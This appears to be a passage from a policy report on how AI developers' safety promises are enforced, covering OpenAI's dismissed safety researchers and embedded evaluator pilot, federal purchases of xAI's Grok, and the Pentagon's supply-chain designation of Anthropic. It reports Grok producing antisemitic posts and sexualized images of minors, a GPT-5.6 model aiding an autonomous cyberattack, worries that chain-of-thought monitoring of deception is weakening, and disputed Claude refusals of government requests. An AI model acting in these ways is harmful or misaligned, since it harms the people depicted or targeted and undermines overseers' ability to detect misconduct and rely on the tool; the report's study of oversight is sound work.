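A modest chilling effect can greatly reduce the chance of detection. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped a promised test, and each has a 10% chance of telling someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 65%. If a few dismissals lower each person's chance to 3%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 26%. In the repeated-dealing example with d = 0.9, a promise held only if detection was at least 56% likely, so this drop alone would make the promise fail.

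Outside evaluators are under pressure too, because the company they evaluate controls their access. METR (2026) stated in June that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. That disclosure helps readers judge the report. METR declined to comment on the October dismissals. This may have been ordinary discretion about another organization's staff, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be careful about what it says.

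### Departures and policy after the dismissals

David Robinson, another safety employee, publicly left OpenAI at about the same time. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, and argued in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture at OpenAI was broken. His main criticism was that the company finds problems by releasing models and fixing what goes wrong, which he said guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable.

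Robinson's resignation is weak evidence that the dismissals had an effect. The essay appeared only two days after news of the dismissals broke, so he had probably already decided to leave, and TechCrunch reported no connection, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) pointed out. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether OpenAI has since found it harder to hire or keep safety researchers.

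The episode suggests that the 2024 reversal had lasting value. Robinson and the three researchers all publicly criticized OpenAI within the same week, and the old exit agreement would have forbidden that criticism if they had signed it. Hilton's warning was also right, since an employee who is free to criticize the company after leaving can still be afraid of losing the job.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let safety staff speak openly with outside experts. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Saying so did not require the company to do anything, so the evaluator programme was the first real test of whether it would act on them.

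On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies AI systems' behaviour) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models). The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It is to have access to intermediate versions of the model and to monitoring records, which is much more than a tester gets by sending prompts to a finished model.

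It is still well short of what an employee can see. The table compares the pilot with Altman's pledge and with the advice in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared nine days after the pledge:

| | Pledge or advice | November pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing (Altman), continuous (GovAI) | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo's team of six |
| Talking to staff | Employee-like access (Altman) | Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
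| Internal messages | Employee-like access (Altman) | No access to Slack, the company's chat system |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly (GovAI) | Two reports from Apollo, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

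The rules on employee conversations are particularly important for detecting broken promises. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test was skipped, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. A reader could therefore learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but would not necessarily learn what it was.

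Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, although the pilot could still grow into what Altman promised. Some restrictions are reasonable for a first attempt, since an evaluator with free access to internal messages would see personal information and trade secrets unrelated to safety, but Altman had made the pledge without these limits. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI was therefore already adding conditions before it dismissed the researchers.

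### Business customers and investors

There is much less evidence about business customers and investors than about app users. A company that builds its software around a model cannot switch as easily as a person can delete an app, and it rarely announces why it chose a supplier. Researchers could ask buyers to choose between a supplier with independently verified tests and one that costs 10% less, then compare their answers with what they actually buy. This would be more informative than asking whether safety matters, because almost everyone would say yes.

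Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic for withdrawing its promise. The company went public nine months later at a value of about $1.5 trillion, although its rapid growth could easily have hidden a modest penalty. Some investors may have welcomed the withdrawal, because keeping a promise to pause might have forced the company to stop selling its best product. If so, investors would reward a developer for dropping a costly promise, and the threat of losing them would work against safety.

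Staff have a similar conflict of interest, since much of their pay is in equity. In 2024 the exit agreements threatened that equity, so staff had both financial and principled reasons to object. But a long delay to a major release could lower the equity's value, so supporting one could go against their financial interest. If a six-month pause reduced the company's value by 10%, for example, an employee with $2 million in equity would lose $200,000.

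After the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a letter asking for slower development of the most advanced systems.

### Whether this pressure has enforced a costly promise

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, about two months after the staff letter, is the best candidate for a case where staff pressure changed a company's plans. Employees who had asked for caution may have influenced the decision, but no public account shows that OpenAI would have released the model if they had stayed quiet.

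The evaluator pledge is a better-documented case of pressure, and there the pressure partly worked. After the hack, public alarm and a similar pledge by Anthropic made it awkward for OpenAI to offer nothing, and four outside groups obtained access they had not had before. Critics quickly noticed the missing parts, but OpenAI had not provided them by early December. With the exit agreements and the surveillance clause, by contrast, OpenAI could satisfy its critics by changing some text.

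The researchers' request about monitoring could become a much harder test of this pressure. OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems look for deception or sabotage by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The researchers wrote that this method is becoming less reliable, and asked OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make it worse. If OpenAI agreed, keeping its promise could mean giving up a faster or more capable model while a competitor builds one. Users would see only a slightly worse product, and the safety staff, who would be best placed to notice a breach, are now unsure what they may tell outsiders.

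## Grok in US government procurement

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had two of the most widely reported safety failures of any leading AI model, and the US government expanded its use of Grok after both. Both failures were public, and organised critics quickly asked officials to act, so difficulty in detecting misconduct cannot explain why the government kept buying Grok.

### From the July 2025 posts to a 42-cent deal

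PolitiFact reported that in early July 2025 Grok generated posts praising Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and that xAI temporarily took it offline. Grok had also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code. Somebody had apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's replies) telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the line.

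On 14 July, days after the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). This was one of the Pentagon's four awards to AI developers that month, so officials had probably planned it before the posts appeared, but they did not withhold it afterwards.

The General Services Administration (GSA) seems to have been more cautious. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that GSA staff met xAI on 4 June and that an xAI service agreement carried the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In August WIRED reported that a planned deal had fallen through, and two of its sources believed Grok's hateful posts were the reason. FedScoop found that the reseller Carahsoft no longer listed Grok for federal buyers, and that GSA had left Grok out of USAi, its new platform for trying AI models.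 GSA replied that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

Whatever it was, it ended within weeks, when GSA announced on 25 September that any federal agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help install them. An official told FedScoop that GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour and looked for its cause. GSA's data office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines (FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*).

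The July posts may not have been the only reason for the pause. Musk had broken with President Trump in June and called for his impeachment. The two men appeared together again on 21 September, four days before the deal. Roytburg (2025) called the timing striking in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*. Testing alone could also have taken a few weeks.

The timing suggests that the posts caused the removal. If GSA approved the agreement on 26 June, it did so after Musk's quarrel with Trump had begun, so the quarrel alone is a poor explanation for a reversal later that summer. Politics may better explain Grok's return, since Futurism described a White House push to deploy it after the removal. The pause therefore looks like a real but small reputational penalty, since xAI lost a few weeks' access to customers who would each have paid 42 cents.

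### Sexual images and classified work

In December 2025 Grok began generating sexualized images of women and minors without their consent when users on X asked for them. According to Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), it produced about one such image per minute on 28 December, which would be 1,440 that day. The Washington Post passage cited in the letter gives that rate only for "one point last week", so the daily total may have been much lower.

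Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that Grok generated images only when users asked for them. xAI said it had added safeguards. Branch replied in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that independent tests still found the problem on Grok's own website and app. Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has led the campaign against federal use of Grok.

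In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified settings. Officials at several agencies had raised concerns beforehand, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 February cited in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). GSA officials had warned that the model was overly compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

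Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, took his concerns about Grok to the White House, and that chief of staff Susie Wiles then called xAI. The company said it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. A 2024 National Security Agency review had also rated Grok a higher security risk than Anthropic's Claude, but xAI had since replaced its models.

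xAI agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios, according to the copy of the Journal's report in the AI Incident Database. This gave Grok a clear advantage with the Pentagon, because Anthropic had refused similar terms and Google and OpenAI were approved only for unclassified work at the time.

In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Pentagon had reportedly ignored other agencies' concerns (Senator Warren's office, 2026). She wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about Grok's safeguards, or whether the department had checked them.

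### Three letters to the White House budget office

Public Citizen organised three letters to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies use AI. The first was *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, and the second was *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025).

| Letter | Groups signing | Main complaint | Main request | What followed |
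|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | More than 30 | Antisemitic and false outputs, and no published safety tests | Prohibit Grok throughout the government | GSA announced its deal with xAI four weeks later |
| 29 October 2025 | 25 | The GSA deal breaks the administration's own rules | Suspend Grok until a compliance review, publish all safety tests and explain the deal to Congress | GSA and OMB did not answer a reporter's questions |
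| 2 February 2026 | 30 | Sexual images of women and minors | Suspend Grok, investigate how agencies came to use it and state the legal basis for keeping it | No known public reply from OMB, and the Pentagon agreed to classified use that month |

xAI answered questions about the second letter with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*. The most encouraging response came from Forst, who was then awaiting confirmation as head of GSA. He told senators that he had not been involved in the deal and was open to looking into how it came about.

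All three letters argued that Grok did not meet two sets of rules. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025 to prevent "woke AI", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. OMB's memos on AI require agencies to manage the risks of the systems they use, and in some cases to stop using them.

The groups' best evidence on the executive order came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with examples of Grok's antisemitism in September 2025, he said they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Public Citizen went too far in calling this an official acknowledgment that Grok broke the order, because Kratsios was talking about particular outputs and not about the version GSA had tested. Every language model makes some false statements, so the order is hard to apply without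 a standard for how many are too many.

### When an agency must stop using an AI system

The rule on stopping is in Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually known as M-25-21. It tells agencies that they "must cease the use of the AI" if they cannot properly reduce its risks. That sounds like a ban on dangerous products, but the detailed instructions are much narrower:

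1. The agency decides whether a particular use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to benefits. Screening applications for public housing would normally count. Summarizing a meeting would not.
2. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system first, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and keep a suitable degree of human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.
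3. If the use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they complied.
4. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally has to publish a summary.

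The agency that wants to use the system therefore also decides whether it is too risky. OMB can ask for documents, but the memo contains no procedure for banning a product from the whole government. The memo gives the public no rights, so Public Citizen could not sue to enforce it. It exempts small pilots and does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, so it probably does not apply to most of the Pentagon's classified use.

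The memo also regulates individual uses of AI, while the groups wanted the government to stop using Grok altogether. An agency that lets staff draft emails with Grok can comply with the memo even if the public version is generating sexual images on X. Those images are evidence about how well xAI controls its models, but they are not a risk created by the agency's use. The second letter also claimed that the memo required GSA to publish its assessment of Grok. The memo only requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact.

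Branch's broader argument is more persuasive. Agencies may stop using an AI system when new evidence undermines their earlier judgement, and they don't need proof of wrongdoing to suspend it pending review. But the memo doesn't seem to require them to stop using Grok for ordinary office work, although Branch argues that they must.

### The case for buying Grok

One argument for buying Grok was its low price. Under the GSA agreement, the 24 largest departments and agencies could all buy it for $10.08 in total, or 42 cents each. Price alone was no reason to prefer Grok, since OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google charged 47 cents and Meta's models were free. But Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, wanted "strong competition and market tension" between suppliers. He argued that when one company improves its model, the others have to respond.

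A price this low also makes exclusion from the agreement almost worthless as a penalty. xAI stood to lose the chance to sell agencies something more expensive later, and what Roytburg called a "coveted stamp of approval". The later sales could become substantial. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI was replacing its nominal price with one based on agencies' usage.

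A second argument is that agencies do not use the version of Grok that replies to users on X. A government version can have different instructions, and an agency can restrict what staff do with it. If a bad system prompt caused the July posts, removing it might have solved that problem. GSA's attempt to reproduce the behaviour was a sensible way to check.

But some of the faults that worried officials could carry over, because different instructions wouldn't necessarily fix them. Musk said after the July posts that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and GSA staff later reported a similar weakness. A model that is easy to steer could give a military analyst the answer the analyst seemed to want. Futurism reported that officials also thought Grok was more vulnerable than its rivals to data poisoning, in which false or malicious material corrupts what a model learns.

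*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cleared Grok for Impact Level 5, its highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance is good evidence that the computers running Grok are suitable for sensitive data, but little evidence that Grok's answers are reliable.

Defenders can also point to Grok's competitors. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). An agency that excluded every developer whose model failed that test would have to exclude all four. Branch answers that one company's faults do not excuse another's. That is right for the sexual images,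 where Grok's failure was unusually severe, but a fair rule based on the terrorism test would have to apply to all four developers.

### Where Grok stood in late 2026

By late 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX and had several routes into the government:

| Users | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal agency | 42 cents per agency under the GSA agreement | Open until March 2027 |
| Pentagon staff, unclassified work | Grok for Government, on the department's GenAI.mil platform | Available since 31 August 2026 |
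| Pentagon, classified work | All lawful uses | Agreed in February 2026 |
| Visitors to America.gov, a federal website | Not public | Reported in September 2026 |

The America.gov entry is the least certain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) relies on a post that Musk shared, which said only that Grok was "helping" to power the site.

GenAI.mil is potentially the largest of these, because it is open to about 3 million people. It had 1.7 million users when Grok arrived, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those users signed up when the platform offered only Google's Gemini, so the figure does not show how many people use Grok. The Defense Department is exempt from the requirement that most civilian agencies publish a yearly list of how they use AI.

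Particle.news reported in its summary that several agencies had reduced their day-to-day use of Grok by the time of the classified approval. This form of exclusion requires no finding or announcement, so other developers are unlikely to learn from it.

State and foreign governments acted mainly against Grok's public service. In early 2026 California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing fake sexual images of minors, and Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation. The EU, Britain, India and Malaysia began investigations or inquiries. California's order did not stop US agencies from buying Grok.

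### Law, dependence or political will

Grok's critics clearly met the second of the five conditions for enforcing a promise, since anyone on X could see the outputs. The fifth was less of an obstacle than it would be for a catastrophe. Although many people had already suffered harm, a penalty after the July posts could still have given xAI a reason to improve its safeguards before December.

After the July posts, xAI promised tighter safeguards without saying what they would be, so nobody could prove that the December images broke that promise. xAI's safety framework set a numerical limit on dishonesty, and in August 2025 the company released a model that apparently exceeded it. None of the three letters cited this, although it was closer to a provable breach than anything in them.

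A stronger legal trigger would have helped, but officials could act without one. GSA seems to have paused its deal in August 2025, and several agencies reduced their use of Grok, apparently without a formal finding. The gap in M-25-21 explains why nobody had to exclude Grok, but not why officials who were free to exclude it chose to buy more.

Civilian agencies could have rejected xAI without running short of models, because they could get three or four others for a dollar or less. Rejecting it was harder for classified work in February 2026, because the Pentagon would have had to rely on Anthropic during a dispute over terms. That changed within days, when OpenAI made its own classified agreement.

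The merger with SpaceX may have created a different kind of dependence. FedScoop had already noted concerns in 2025 about the government's growing reliance on SpaceX and its Starlink satellite service. The government could stop using Grok without changing its contracts with SpaceX, but officials might hesitate to start a dispute with a supplier they need for other services.

Political will was probably the main thing missing. Forst's concerns reached the White House, but the Pentagon went ahead anyway. Trump may also have liked Grok personally. In a letter to him, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cited press reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025 and thought it "ingenious". They are his political opponents, but they were relying on published reports, including one based on a TIME interview.

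Musk's connections are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the government was also lenient with OpenAI. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies got access to the company's GPT-5.6 models only weeks after one of them had helped carry out an autonomous cyberattack. The administration wanted its agencies to adopt AI quickly, and in M-25-21 it told them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". This gives officials little reason to exclude any major developer over its safety record.

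GSA will have an easier opportunity in March 2027, when the 42-cent offer expires. It could let the offer lapse without having to prove that xAI did anything wrong. It could also agree to renew the offer only if xAI publishes its safety tests, as the groups proposed in October 2025.

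## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, whose Claude models it had used since 2024, in the same month that it agreed to put Grok into classified settings. Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses of Claude, and it refused to remove those prohibitions when the Pentagon told it to. Officials did not accuse the company of breaking a safety promise.

### The contract dispute

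The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had good relations with Anthropic until early 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for national security work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and strike it without a human decision.

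In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

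Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide on such uses of AI, though a spokesperson's statement is not binding and the law can change.

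On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

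### Two statutes, and how they differ from debarment

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that attackers could get into military systems through counterfeit or malicious components. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too. The D.C. Circuit explains how it works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

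Sections 3252 and 4713 both define a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise interfere with it. Section 3252 covers acts by "an adversary", who may "otherwise subvert" the system, while section 4713 covers acts by "any person", who may "otherwise manipulate" it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
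| Ground | Risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Risk of sabotage or manipulation by any person | Misconduct that shows the firm is not presently responsible |
| What officials must show | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same | A preponderance of the evidence, or a conviction or civil judgment |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, but the statute requires none to the supplier beforehand | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent | To the firm, which has 30 days to respond |
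| Court review | Anthropic sued in an ordinary federal trial court | Only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | In an ordinary federal trial court |
| What it bars | Supplying the Defense Department's national security systems | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts to do work for it | Nearly all new contracts at every agency |

A supplier can receive a designation without any past misconduct. A designation is narrower than debarment but can last longer than debarment's usual three years, since Hegseth's letter under section 3252 set no end date.

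A proposed debarment also takes effect at once, but the firm can then dispute the facts. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not receive the determination behind the letter until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Contractors could not easily tell what the designation required of them. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department interpreted the section 3252 designation narrowly in court. Under that reading, defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Yet on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and write the ban into all contracts with defence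 suppliers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Cautious contractors may therefore stop using Claude even for work where the law allows it.

### The California ruling

Because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 designation, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, and they ended in opposite results:

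| Measure | Whom it cut off from Anthropic | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | California: unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's announcement | Every company that does business with the military | California: unlawful retaliation, and no statute allowed it |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon's national security systems | California: unlawful retaliation, and outside the statute |
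| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit: lawful |

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first three on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling did not cover a few agencies that had taken no relevant action.

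Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years, and Lin found no record of anyone in government calling the company a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

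She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Michael had written that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model after delivering it to a military system, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left officials' distrust of the company as the only difference.

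The government's own conduct made it hard to believe that Anthropic was a danger. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also found procedural failures. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban, the letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract, although the department's rules require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

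### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

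Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supply-chain risk does not require hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". It therefore considered what Anthropic did to Claude, regardless of the company's reasons.

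Under that reading, the evidence was easy to find. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

Lin had drawn different conclusions from what appear to be two of the same events. In the first, Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Neither event suggests sabotage, but both are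 relevant if the test is whether a supplier's restrictions might interfere with a customer's work.

Katsas rejected Anthropic's free-speech argument because of the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when he refused the contract term. The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice, because the department had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision.

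The different statutes explain part of the disagreement, because "an adversary" implies hostility more clearly than "any person" does. The scope of the measures may help explain why the judges also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit was judging roughly a decision to stop using a product, and a refused contract term is a natural reason for that. Lin was also judging measures that would stop the housing finance agency from using Claude, or forbid a shipbuilder from using it for payroll, and a refused contract term is a poor reason for those. Still, she held that the designation itself was retaliatory, and the two courts cannot both be right about that if the same official signed both designations on the same day for the same reasons.

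Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as protection against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department dislikes presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She did not decide the free-speech question because she thought the law did not authorize the designation.

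On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation stands until the court acts. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

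### The case for the government

Before an operation, a commander has to know what every system will do. No air force would buy a fighter jet whose manufacturer decided which lawful missions it could fly, and an AI model that analyses intelligence or plans strikes may matter as much as the jet. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the military should not have to accept.

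Anthropic's lack of remote access only partly answers this. The company cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but the model keeps any refusals it was trained to make. Testing will catch many of these refusals, but it cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war. A buyer that cannot inspect how a product reaches its decisions has to rely unusually heavily on its makers.

The contract terms could also cause trouble without any technical control. Whether a programme counts as "mass surveillance" is often debatable, and officers might hesitate while lawyers argued about it. According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection, since an officer defending against an incoming attack may have seconds to act.

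Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court majority wrote that in a republic it is "the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government replied that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from systems built by contractors. But in the California case, its lawyers said the department could tell contractors not to use Claude even where the section 3252 designation did not apply. If so, the department had a less drastic way to get most of what it needed.

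### Objections from Anthropic and industry

CCIA, whose members sell technology to the government, argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure American suppliers. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products. The majority's reading makes it hard to distinguish a supplier that states its limits openly, which lets the buyer go elsewhere, from a saboteur who depends on the buyer not knowing.

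Legal critics add that the majority misread the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The words next to "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", also support Henderson. But "extract data" is more neutral and "any person" is broad, so the majority's reading is not absurd.

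Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing. The associations have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over contractors, but the timing supports their complaint, since Michael wrote the justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude too dangerous for contractors to use while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could answer that removing a model overnight from systems in use could be more dangerous than keeping it for a while. That answer is easier to accept if the worry is unwanted refusals than if it is sabotage.

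### How quickly the government acted

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order, when the General Services Administration removed it from its USAi platform and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. These agencies mostly used Claude for general work, which other models could do.

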